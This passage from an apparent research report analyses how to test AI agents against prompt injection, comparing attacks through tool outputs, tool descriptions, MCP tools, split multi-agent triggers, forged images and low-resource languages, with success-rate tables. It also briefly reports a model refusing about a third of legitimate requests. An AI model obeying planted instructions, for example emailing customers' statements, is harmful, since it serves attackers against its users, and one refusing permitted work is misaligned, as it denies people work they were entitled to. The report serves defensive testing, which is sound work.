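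An extra assumption can narrow this range. If neither change ever helps the defender, the combination must succeed at least 8% of the time. But this assumption may well be false for a model that reads Swahili badly, and it doesn't give an upper bound. To get one, the bank would have to assume a limit on how strongly the two factors reinforce each other, which is what it wants to find out.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing image and text classifiers, treats two changes to an input as independent when the chances of a correct answer multiply. If a model is right 90% of the time with one change and 80% with another, the expected rate with both is 72%. At the bank, multiplying the attacks' failure rates, after allowing for the baseline, gives a predicted success rate of 10.8% for the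 combined attack, almost the same as adding gives.

Multiplying the rates at which attacks *succeed* gives a very different answer. Swahili multiplies the baseline by 2.5 and tool delivery multiplies it by 4, so the prediction is 2% × 10 = 20%. If the measured rate were 15%, the interaction would be harmful on the additive scale and protective on the multiplicative scale. Adding is probably better for a bank, since it counts extra successful attacks per hundred attempts, and those cost the bank money. But anyone who reports an interaction, or the lack of one, should print all four rates so readers can check.

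### Are there too many combinations to test?

The obvious objection to crossed testing is that it requires too many tests. Covering every combination of five entry points, ten languages, four conversation lengths, three sets of permissions and six attacker goals would require the bank to test 5 × 10 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 3,600 combinations. At 100 attempts each, that is 360,000 attempts.

A much smaller plan starts from a baseline, such as an English request in the chat window, and changes one factor at a time. It needs only 24 conditions: the baseline, plus 4 + 9 + 3 + 2 + 5 changes. But it covers only 102 of the 299 pairs of levels from different factors, and misses pairs such as Swahili with an uploaded invoice. The baseline covers 10 pairs, and each of the other 23 conditions adds 4, because it combines one changed level with the baseline levels of the other four factors.

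In each of the 197 missing pairs, such as Swahili with an invoice, both levels differ from the baseline. Specialist vendors who each vary their own factor and leave the rest at baseline are together carrying out this plan, even if none would choose it for the whole job.

Covering every pair takes at least 60 conditions, because ten languages and six goals form 60 pairs and each condition can include only one of them. At 100 attempts each, that is 6,000 attempts. Anthropic made 8,000 in each of its two series of coding attacks without injection safeguards. So the objection holds for the full set of 3,600 but not for pairs, at least for a tester with an automated attack tool.

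The usual way to pack pairs into few tests is a covering array, a table in which each row is a test and each column a factor. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from NIST, illustrate the idea with three on-off switches. Here it is with three of the bank's factors:

| Test | In Swahili? | In a document? | Late in a long conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
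| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so four tests cover every pair, instead of the eight needed to try every combination of all three factors. The reduction grows quickly with more factors. For ten on-off factors, Kuhn and colleagues cover every combination of any *three* settings in 13 tests, instead of the 1,024 needed to try everything.

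The array above does not include a test of a Swahili document late in a long conversation. Guaranteeing every combination of three factors requires a stronger array, whose size depends on the number of levels in each factor. The bank would need at least 10 × 6 × 5 = 300 conditions to cover every combination of levels from three factors, and at least 1,200 for four. Covering arrays save the most tests when there are many factors with few levels each, but the bank has few factors, and one of them, language, has ten levels.

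*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) adds that the method works only as well as the tester's choice of factors and levels. If nobody lists language as a factor, an array can cover every pair of levels with tests that are all in English. A single level for Swahili also hides differences between formal Swahili, slang and a mixture of Swahili and English.

A covering array is good for finding failures, but its average result does not estimate how often customers will meet them, because the array gives rare combinations much more weight than real use does. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) selected test images to cover combinations of two, three and four properties, and found that none of these test sets reproduced the developer's quality figures.

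### How many factors does a failure need?

Testing every pair of conditions would be enough if no failure needed more than two. NIST researchers investigated this for ordinary software by reading bug reports and counting the conditions needed to trigger each failure. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. The 2010 guide gives figures for six kinds of system. Each column below shows the percentage of failures that needed no more than the number of conditions in its heading.

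| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (planted errors) | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

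No failure in the table needed more than six factors, which is encouraging for anyone planning a finite test. But in network security, testing one factor at a time would have found only 17% of the failures, and testing every pair would have found 62%. By contrast, of 3,045 publicly reported denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable, 93% needed a single factor and 99% needed at most two.

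Only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and simple failures may be easier to describe fully. Some browser and server reports were unclear about which conditions were necessary, so the researchers counted conservatively and may have overstated the most complicated cases. NIST now calls the general pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing combinations of four to six factors, but warns that even this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

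There are good reasons to doubt that the rule carries over to AI models. One likely reason it holds for ordinary programs is that they make decisions at explicit branches, such as "if the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2", and most branches involve few variables. Kuhn and colleagues report that 74% of 7,685 branch conditions in aircraft software used one variable and 94% used at most two. A language model has no such branch for Swahili invoices. Its behaviour depends on weights learned in training, and one word can change how it treats all the others. Kuhn (2021), in *Assured Autonomy*, lists whether the pattern holds for autonomous systems as an open research question.

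The 2004 study also warns that covering combinations may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. An agent's work is a sequence of messages and tool calls, and their order may matter as much as their contents.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, provide some direct evidence from AI models that answer questions about pictures. They altered the pictures, for example with blur, and the questions, for example with typing errors. Each request had 40 versions with only the picture or only the question altered, and 400 with both altered. They then looked at the requests that a model had answered correctly in the original and in all 40 single-change versions. Three of the four models failed at least one combined version of 21–29% of these requests, and the fourth did so for 61%.

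Some of this happens because a request has ten times as many chances to fail in 400 versions as in 40. But the failures aren't random noise. When Wan and Wang reran two models' failures, about 90% recurred, while fewer than 1% of comparable passes turned into failures.

They treated the kind and strength of each alteration as separate factors, four in all, and built covering arrays of 25 tests that included every pair of levels. These arrays found only 51–57% of the vulnerable requests. Starting with the strongest alterations found 61–68% with the same number of tests, and an order based on where other models had failed found 66–80%. The failures tended to need a particular setting of all four factors, which is consistent with the rule that covering combinations of six factors is enough, but is evidence against covering only pairs.

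Arif and colleagues are more optimistic. They ran tests with one or two changes, trained a small model on the results, and used it to predict the effect of three or four changes together. The error in overall robustness was below 7%, with 60–80% fewer model runs. This is good evidence that the effects of complicated combinations can be predicted, but it doesn't solve the problem with split testing, because the method needs two-factor results that separate vendors never produce. An error of several per cent is also large compared with an attack success rate of 2%.

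Both studies used accidental changes such as blur and typing errors, but an attacker can choose which changes to combine. In two of the models that Wan and Wang tested, fewer than 0.6% of the combined versions failed, yet more than a quarter of the requests had at least one version that failed. An ordinary user would rarely meet such a failure, but an attacker who could try all 400 versions would find it. Attackers can also change things that no tester listed as a factor, such as the tone of the instruction or a made-up deadline. The NIST percentages therefore support testing pairs first, but they don't justify telling the bank that it has covered everything an attacker might do.

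### The statistical cost of a crossed test

Even a single pair of factors takes more attempts than one might expect. In a balanced two-by-two test, the tester makes the same number of attempts in each of the four conditions. The main effect of language is its average effect across both kinds of delivery:

½ × [(p10 − p00) + (p11 − p01)].

The interaction is the *difference* between those two effects, (p11 − p01) − (p10 − p00), which is the earlier formula rearranged. Both calculations use all four rates, but each rate has a weight of one half in the main effect and one in the interaction. Variance, a measure of random error, grows with the square of the weight. The interaction estimate therefore has four times the variance of the main effect, so it needs four times as many attempts to be equally precise.

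With 100 attempts in each condition, the bank's interaction of 19 points would have a margin of error of about 12 points (at 95% confidence), so the bank could tell that it was harmful but not estimate its size precisely. The protective interaction of −5 points would have a margin of about 9, so the bank couldn't distinguish it from zero. With 400 attempts in each condition, that margin would shrink to just over 4 points, barely enough to detect the effect. An experiment that finds "no significant interaction" may have been too small to detect one.

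But a bank that only wants to know whether the combination is dangerous can test Swahili instructions in documents directly, without estimating the interaction. With a hundred attempts, it could measure a 30% success rate to within about 9 percentage points. If none succeeded, the true rate for attacks of that kind would probably be below 3%, provided the attempts were varied enough to count as separate trials. The full two-by-two test is useful if the bank also wants to know why the rate is high, or whether separate tests could have predicted it.

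### Is it enough to block one link?

A security engineer might reply that the bank doesn't need to understand combinations if it can stop them all at one point. The attacker can steal the statements only if the Swahili instruction reaches the model, the model follows it, the email tool runs and the message gets out to the attacker. If any of these steps is impossible, the attack fails, and the vendor who checked that step has done enough.

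This logic is correct. The attack's success rate is the product of its chances of passing each step, given that it passed the earlier ones, so it can't exceed the smallest of those chances. Brundage and colleagues accept the practical version, that strong controls around a model with worrying abilities can keep the risk low.

An attack's chance of getting past each safeguard has to be estimated under the combined conditions. Suppose a filter stops 95% of planted instructions in English. The injection vendor might conclude that no more than 5% of attacks can succeed. But if the filter stops only 40% of planted instructions in Swahili, up to 60% of attacks in Swahili could succeed. Relying on one safeguard to limit the success of the whole attack is therefore a weak argument when that safeguard is a filter or a refusal, because both depend on models that perform differently across languages.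 The argument is much stronger for ordinary code that ignores language, such as a list of approved email addresses, which works equally well whatever language was used to trick the model.

The link also has to be one that the attacker can't avoid. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, Opus never agreed to write vulnerable code, but the attacker used another route that didn't require it to. An instruction that changes the account number on a payment similarly gets around the bank's list of approved addresses.

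Leveson (2004) argues that models of accidents as a chain of events suit broken physical parts and fairly simple systems, but fit newer kinds of system less well. An added safeguard can even contribute to an accident. Dulac and colleagues describe a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off, stopped the flow of coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

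Dulac and colleagues still offer remedies, which support a better version of the one-link argument. Designers can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every way a ship might sink. They can also reduce the connections between parts, as air traffic control does by dividing the sky into sectors and limiting how aircraft pass between them. Dulac and colleagues consider such measures more effective than adding protective devices, and often cheaper.

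For the bank, that could mean taking the email tool away from the agent that opens customers' files. This would stop the theft by email in every language, including untested ones, and would probably do more good than another round of tests with Swahili prompts. The bank would still have to check that the agent can't ask a second agent to send the message.

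## Experiments that change where an attack enters an agent

The bank still doesn't know how often a planted instruction would succeed against its agent, and the only way to find out is to run the attacks. In 2026 several groups of researchers did this under controlled conditions, mostly by keeping the attacker's text fixed and moving it from one part of the agent's surroundings to another. These experiments measure what a tester misses by leaving out one of those surfaces. Fewer researchers have used two attacks at once, which is necessary to measure what a tester misses by leaving out a combination, and the evidence for missed combinations is much weaker than for missed surfaces.

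### The same text in a tool's output and in its description

Before choosing a tool, an agent reads a description written by the tool's author. After calling the tool, the agent reads its output. An attacker who controls the tool can plant an instruction in either the description or the output.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) compared the two places directly in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*. They tested 13 models on the four task suites of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out a user's tasks in simulated applications while an attacker tries to divert it. The suites cover banking, travel, general office work and the workplace chat program Slack.

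The agent ran twice for each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal, once with the planted text in a tool's output and once with the same text in the tool's description. Nothing else changed, and a script checked the agent's actions to decide whether the attack had succeeded. The table gives average attack success rates across the four suites for five of the models.

| Model | Text in the tool's output | Text in the tool's description |
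|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

A buyer choosing between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 would pick Gemini after a test of outputs and GPT-4.1 after a test of descriptions, by a wide margin each time. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two surfaces. About 39 would have if the two rankings were unrelated, so a model's rank on one surface was almost no guide to its rank on the other. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 were involved in many of the reversals, but 19 of the 55 pairs among the other 11 models also changed order. A few reversals may be noise, because some of those models had similar scores and some suites had only 25 attempts per model and surface.

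For most models, though, testing only outputs gives roughly the right risk figure for the worse surface. Compared with testing both surfaces and taking the worse result, it missed 9.1 percentage points of risk on average, but only 1.4 at the median. Without Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, the average falls to 2.1 points.

The two exceptions are the models that a careful buyer would have chosen, because they were the only two on which attacks through outputs succeeded less than 10% of the time. Attacks through descriptions succeeded well over 10% of the time on both.

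So a tester confined to one surface can rank models wrongly. A contract that covered more surfaces would fix this. Sakib and colleagues never put the text in both places at once, so their results don't show whether attacking two surfaces together does more damage than attacking one. Over 6,830 attempts, they found a very strong interaction between the surface and the choice of model. This means that no surface is the most dangerous for every model, but it isn't evidence that two attacks reinforce each other.

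### Can a tester predict the weaker surface?

Sakib and colleagues tested whether a model's weaker surface stays the same from one job to the next, which would let a tester look up earlier results and attack only that surface. They set aside one suite at a time, found each model's weaker surface on the other three, and predicted that it would also be the weaker one on the suite they had set aside.

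The prediction was right in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%), while always guessing "output" would have been right in about 65%. Attacks on the predicted surface succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for attacks on outputs alone and 46.5% for a tester who always knew the weaker surface. The 95% confidence interval for the gain over outputs alone runs from −1.5 to 18.2 percentage points, so with only 13 models, the gain could be due to chance.

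Choosing which surface to test in a new family of models based on results from other families gave a success rate of 30.5%, worse than testing outputs alone. Running five paired trials of both surfaces for each model and suite worked much better, recovering about 73% of the gap between testing outputs alone and knowing which surface was weaker.

Asking an AI model where to attack doesn't seem to be a good substitute for these trials. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 pick the most promising places to plant an instruction, and its picks did not reliably beat a fixed ranking based on earlier results.

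### Defences that protect one surface

The choice of surface also affects any advice about defences in a vendor's report. Sakib and colleagues tried three defences on three models in the banking suite.

| Defence | Success through output | Success through description | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
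| Putting markers around tool output | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filtering the list of tools | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

A vendor hired to test outputs could truthfully report that repeating the user's request prevented over 40% of successful attacks and helped the agent do its job. The client's agent would still obey more than half of the instructions planted in descriptions. The filter stopped both attacks by withholding tools from the model, but it evidently withheld many tools that the user needed. With only three models and one suite, small differences in the table, such as the apparent rise from 51.1% to 54.6%, mean little.

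### Conflicting evidence about tool descriptions

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, ran a similar comparison on ten open-weight models. They wrote two versions of each of 98 attacks, one with the malicious text in the user's message and one with the same text in a tool's description or output. With the same tools and scoring, most models obeyed the malicious text more often when it was in the user's message. The average difference was 35.8 points for general-purpose models, but only 11.6 for models their developers advertise as built for agents.

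Attacks also succeeded far more often through a tool's description than through its output. Among the models built for agents, the success rates were 53.3% for descriptions and 6.7% for outputs. Among general-purpose models, they were 46.0% and 16.7%. Nine of the ten models followed this pattern.

Sakib and colleagues also tested three of those nine models, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-OSS 20B, and found the opposite, that all three were more vulnerable to attacks in outputs than in descriptions. The results differ probably because Syed and Yasaei used different attacks for the two surfaces, 50 for descriptions and 24 for outputs. They matched each attack only with its own version in the user's message, so their comparison of descriptions with outputs changes the attack as well as its location.

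The comparison by Sakib and colleagues is cleaner, but it relies on a single template for the planted text. In their small replication, which used simpler tasks outside AgentDojo, the result for Llama 3.3 70B reversed, with attacks succeeding 25% of the time through outputs and 75% through descriptions. The weaker surface therefore seems to depend on the attack and the task as well as the model. This is a good reason to test both surfaces rather than use a fixed list of dangerous ones.

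Where an attack enters an agent sometimes makes little difference to its success. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested five attack strategies on AI agents that direct robots. For four of them, success rates differed by at most 10 points between two channels. The paper attributes these small differences to the persuasive framing of the attacks.

Syed and Yasaei also found that giving models tools made them more likely to comply with the same malicious requests from the user. Compliance rose from 24.3% to 52.5% for models built for agents and from 54.0% to 77.7% for general-purpose models. One model, Qwen3 Next 80B, went from 16.0% to 83.7%.

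Part of this increase comes from a change in scoring. An AI judge graded the replies when the model had no tools, while a script checked for tool calls when it had them. One of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and found that the judge had missed 6 of 26 successful attacks. But an error of that size can't explain a jump from 16% to 84%. A language vendor that tested harmful requests on the model without tools could therefore badly underestimate how often the bank's agent would comply with its tools available.

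### Attacks on two surfaces at once

Some attackers will control more than one surface. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, including tools that strangers publish. Whoever runs a malicious MCP tool controls its name and description, the information it requests and its output.

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten models against five single attacks and seven mixed ones, running real tools instead of simulating them. They concluded that mixed attacks reinforce each other. For example, combining an instruction in a tool's description with an output that impersonates the user succeeded 56.1% of the time on average, compared with 20.2% for the description alone and 45.7% for the impersonation alone.

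That comparison is misleading because different models are weak against different attacks. The description succeeded 48.9% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.6% against GPT-4o mini, while the impersonation succeeded 0.3% and 91.8% of the time, respectively. An attacker with both options could use the more effective one on each model and succeed 57.0% of the time on average, slightly more often than with the mixture.

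The next table compares each mixed attack with the strongest of its parts that were measured separately. For the first two mixtures, the last column uses whichever single attack was stronger on each model. For the other five, it uses the only part that Zhang and colleagues measured separately.

| Mixed attack | Both together | Strongest measured part |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in description + output impersonating the user | 56.1% | 57.0% |
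| Instruction in description + false error message | 52.9% | 47.4% |
| Look-alike tool name + false error message | 14.6% | 39.2% |
| Promotional description + false error message | 30.4% | 39.2% |
| Promotional description + output impersonating the user | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Promotional description + request for unneeded data | 42.5% | 76.5% |
| Redirection from another tool + request for unneeded data | 53.8% | 76.5% |

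Only one mixture did better than its strongest part on average. The low figures for look-alike names and promotional descriptions don't show that these tricks make attacks less effective, because the tests with and without them differed in another way. In the mixed attacks, the agent could also choose a legitimate tool, and the trick was meant to lure it to the malicious one. The corresponding single attacks gave it no legitimate alternative. Measuring the lure's effect would require a test with the same choice of tools but no lure, which the benchmark doesn't include. In the last row, neither test offered a legitimate alternative, but the mixed attack needed an extra step, which gave it another chance to fail.

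The averages also hide very large effects on single models. On Llama 3.3 70B, combining a planted description with a false error message worked 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the error message alone and 0% for the description alone. On Qwen3 8B, the combination worked 22% of the time, compared with 67% for the error message alone and 1% for the description alone. If the success rate without any attack is zero, the interactions are about +39 and −46 percentage points.

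This is good evidence for the third premise of the case against split assurance, that combinations can behave differently from their parts. Someone who had seen only the two separate results would have been badly wrong about both models, in opposite directions. But the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that combining attacks usually makes them worse for the defender.

An attacker can also build an interaction on purpose. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split an attack between a phrase in the user's request and hidden text inside one member of a team of agents. They tested neither half, each half alone, and both together, which are the four conditions the interaction formula needs. Each half looks harmless and does little alone, so a vendor who examined only one would have no reason to object. The experiment shows what a determined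 attacker can do, but not how often ordinary combinations are dangerous, because the researchers designed the halves to work together.

### Forged images and longer tasks

*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines conversation, forged images and tools in 608 tasks based on real frauds. An attacker talks to someone's personal agent over many turns, posing as a relative, for example, and tries to get money or private information out of it. The attacker can support the story with forged pictures, documents, videos and websites.

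Adding the forged material raised the attack success rate from 19.9% to 29.2%. The agents were fooled more often even though they checked more of the attacker's claims (65.1% of the checkable points, up from 54.7%). The experiment had no condition with the forgeries alone, so nobody can calculate how they interact with the conversation. Still, a tester who used only text would have understated the success rate by about a third.

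Other combinations may help the defender. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a 60% success rate for instructions planted in the result of an agent's first tool call, and 0% for those planted in the fourth or fifth. This is partly because the agent often finished before reaching the later text. It also obeyed less often when it did read the later text, 2 times out of 7 at the third call compared with 12 out of 18 at the first.

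Those numbers are small, and a larger experiment found much less of an effect. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 one office task in which it read four sources, and tested all 24 reading orders over 1,440 runs. The attack succeeded 6.8% of the time when it was in the first source the agent read and 4.9% when it was in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither experiment tests a planted instruction that arrives after an hour of conversation with the user, the case missing from Anthropic's card.

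Crossed tests don't have to be large. The benchmark *LivePI* (2026) crosses three surfaces (email, local documents and shared code snippets) with ten attack techniques and five goals, for a total of 150 cases. A vendor could add a language to such a grid without redesigning it.

### Newer models and real products

Many of the models in these experiments are now old. The best evidence on newer ones comes from Guo and colleagues, who planted identical text on 36 surfaces, including web pages, code files, emails and chat messages. They counted only the runs in which the agent read the text. The table shows results for four of the eight models they tested.

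| Model | Coding | Office workflows | AgentDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |

With this text, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 show almost no difference between surfaces. There are good reasons to doubt that this holds for every attack. If it did, a missing surface would matter much less to a buyer of those models.

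GPT-5.4 also looks nearly immune on the AgentDojo tasks, which agrees with the 0% that Sakib and colleagues measured through outputs. But when Guo and colleagues told it to steal a sensitive file, it followed the instruction at most 17% of the time if the instruction was in a project file and 100% of the time if it was in a tool's description. They published tool-description results only for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 could have the same weakness.

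The text was also the same for every model, whereas a real attacker would adapt it. Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the older GPT-4o and then tried it on GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 33.3% of cases, while three standard attacks in the same places all failed. And resistance to planted text may not extend to fraud. In the tests by He and colleagues, attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.1% against Claude Opus 5. (Claude's caution had a price, since it also refused 32.1% of legitimate requests.)

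None of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 can't substitute for such an experiment, because Anthropic used different attacks on different surfaces.

The software around a model also affects how often attacks succeed. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tests attacks hidden in the images of "skills", packages of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular job. When the model Kimi K3 ran in the coding agent Codex, 38.0% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 17.6% when it ran in Claude Code, a competing agent. Buyers who had only a report on Kimi K3 itself couldn't tell which figure applied to them.

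A single design decision can open or close an attack surface completely. An MCP server can send general instructions as well as descriptions of its tools. In *Nothing Breaks* (2026), an attack placed in those instructions failed in all 40 attempts when the agent ran on OpenAI's development kit, which doesn't show the instructions to the model. Once the researchers changed the software to show them, the attack succeeded in all 40 attempts on both models they tested. The same attack in a tool's description worked every time without that change, because a model can't choose a tool without reading its description.

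The bank's exposure depends largely on who writes the tool descriptions. If its own engineers wrote every tool, a customer who uploads an invoice can't alter the descriptions, so this customer can't make the attack that produced the dramatic results for Gemini 3 Flash. If the agent uses an outside supplier's tools, the supplier, or anyone who breaks into its server, can change what the model reads without sending the bank a document.

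## Experiments that combine language with tool use

Concern about rare languages began with chatbots. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2023 that measured the problem. Yong, Menghini and Bach raised the share of harmful requests that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79% by translating them into low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of their harmful requests in English and 28.25% in Bengali. The rate reached 80.92% when they combined translation with text written to defeat the safeguards.

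Those results concern what a chatbot writes. An agent also has to choose the right tool and fill in its inputs correctly, so an attack has more chances to fail if the agent handles the language poorly. The bank therefore can't use a chatbot study to get its figure for Swahili invoices.

Five more recent experiments ran agents in several languages. In three of them the attacker is the user, so the results are more relevant to the work of the bank's language vendor than to the invoice. The other two include attacks that someone other than the user plants.

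### When the user makes the harmful request

Bonás and colleagues wrote 108 requests of the kind an unscrupulous manager might make, such as an order to show only male candidates in a hiring system. They gave 30 models 21 ordinary office tools and made each request in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. They also tested six social pressure conditions, such as a deadline or an appeal to a superior's authority, and two system prompts. The "ethical" prompt included an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and the "neutral" one omitted it. In total, they ran 194,400 trials.

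Models took the harmful action in 2.76% of trials with the ethical prompt and 13.64% with the neutral one. The effect of language was less consistent. The table shows, for each language, how many of the 30 models took the harmful action more often, less often or equally often compared with English.

| Language | Ethical prompt: more / less / equal | Neutral prompt: more / less / equal |
|---|---|---|
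| Hindi | 14 / 4 / 12 | 18 / 8 / 4 |
| Portuguese | 14 / 5 / 11 | 13 / 11 / 6 |
| Spanish | 10 / 8 / 12 | 22 / 4 / 4 |
| Mandarin | 7 / 9 / 14 | 19 / 7 / 4 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the increase is statistically significant for Hindi and Portuguese with the ethical prompt, and for Hindi and Spanish with the neutral prompt. The Hindi result with the neutral prompt is no longer significant when Bonás and colleagues use only the 102 requests with complete data.

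Spanish may be dangerous even when the developer asks for ethical behaviour, because an effect that is statistically significant under one prompt but not the other may still be the same size under both. With the ethical prompt, many models never did anything harmful in either language, which left little to compare. The translations are another weak point, because an AI model produced them from the Portuguese originals and no bilingual reader checked them systematically.

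Results differed much more between models than between languages. With the ethical prompt, Llama 3.1 8B took the harmful action in 1.23% of English trials and 40.22% of Hindi ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never made a substantive call to a tool that could change anything, in any language or under either prompt. For buyers of these three models, a blunt request was therefore no more dangerous in Hindi than in English.

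However, a blunt request is a weak attack. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more persistent attacker, STING, in which several AI models together play the user. One invents an innocent persona and splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking steps. Another talks the agent through the steps, while two judges check whether the agent has refused and whether it has finished the current step. The attacker can try up to ten plans, each with up to ten turns. The test covered 44 harmful tasks, each in four wordings.

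In English, this raised the average score for completing the harmful task from 35.1 to 72.7 out of 100 for Qwen3-Next, and from 16.0 to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of that gain comes from extra attempts, because Talokar and colleagues compared the best result from up to ten plans with the result of a single direct request.

They then ran three models in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. For each language they estimated a hazard ratio, which compares the chance that the next plan succeeds after all earlier plans have failed with the same chance in English. A ratio of 2 means each new plan is about twice as likely to work as in English.

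Of the 18 comparisons with English, 13 showed no clear difference. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, while Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language. These results are good evidence against a general rule that agents are easier to misuse in rarer languages, especially since French is widely spoken, but they are weaker evidence that language makes no difference. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1's risk per plan in Hindi, relative to English, runs from 0.98 to 1.95, so the true risk could be anywhere from about the same to nearly double.

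### Calling a tool and using what it returns

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separately tested two points at which an agent can stop a harmful request. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that offered direct help with the harmful goal. The model first decided whether to call a tool that fetches the page, a decision they call tool admission. If it called the tool, it received the page and wrote an answer, which an AI judge scored for harmfulness.

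The page was always in English. The models called the tool 46.9% of the time when the request was also in English, and 67.4% on average when it was in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole. Every model's average was higher for the non-English requests.

Nawal and colleagues tested whether the models simply call tools more readily in languages they handle less well, by replacing the harmful requests with harmless requests to summarise a page. Four commercial models called the tool for about 95% of the harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. So these models were much worse at telling the two kinds of request apart in Igbo. When the harmful requests came without an address, the same models called the tool to look things up for 14.9% of them in English and for between 23.9% and 57.9% in the other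 languages.

The next table shows why it helps to keep the two stages separate. The last column is the product of the other two and approximates the share of all requests that ended in a harmful answer through the tool.

| Model and language | Called the tool | Harmful answer after a call | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, English | 21.3% | 44.4% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Haitian Creole | 73.6% | 36.9% | 27% |
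| Gemma 4 31B, English | 34.1% | 77.2% | 26% |
| Gemma 4 31B, Swahili | 39.5% | 72.6% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, English | 64.2% | 40.0% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Swahili | 98.0% | 10.8% | 11% |

About three times as many requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 ended in a harmful answer in Haitian Creole as in English, because the model let many more of the Haitian Creole requests through the first stage. A tester who looked only at the answers it gave after fetching a page would think it slightly safer in Haitian Creole.

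The second column doesn't compare languages fairly, because the requests that get through in Creole differ from those that get through in English. Nawal and colleagues therefore also followed a fixed set of requests, those for which each model had called the tool in English. Among these, the commercial models' rate of harmful answers rose from 45.2% in English to between 66.0% and 83.9% in the other languages, so their safeguards were weaker in those languages at both stages.

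In this experiment, a tool call only fetched a page, which harmed nobody by itself. At the bank, a tool call could itself cause harm, and once the agent has emailed the statements, a safe closing message to the customer would not undo it. For an agent like the bank's, a rise in unwanted tool calls may therefore be more worrying than a rise in harmful text.

Nawal and colleagues also translated the page and left the request in English. This had no consistent effect, though the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 0.9 percentage points in the small models and 3.1 in the commercial ones. The test resembles the case of a Swahili invoice, except that the page contained information the user wanted and no instruction to the agent. A model that safely handles a Swahili page about fraud may still obey a Swahili sentence telling it to send an email.

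Models still replied in English at least 80% of the time when the page was translated. When Nawal and colleagues required the commercial models to answer in the page's language, the rate of harmful answers on matched requests rose from 50.3% to 57.4%. Nearly all of the increase was in Chinese and Hindi, where it averaged 12.3 percentage points. In Igbo and Swahili it was 1.4 points, well within the margin of error, partly because GPT-4.1's rate fell sharply in Swahili while the other three models' rates rose.

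### Inability that looks like refusal

Llama 3.2 3B fetched the page for 98% of the harmful Swahili requests, so it was hardly refusing anything. It gave a harmful answer after only 10.8% of its Swahili calls, its lowest rate in any language, but this is more likely because it didn't understand what the user wanted than because it was safer in Swahili.

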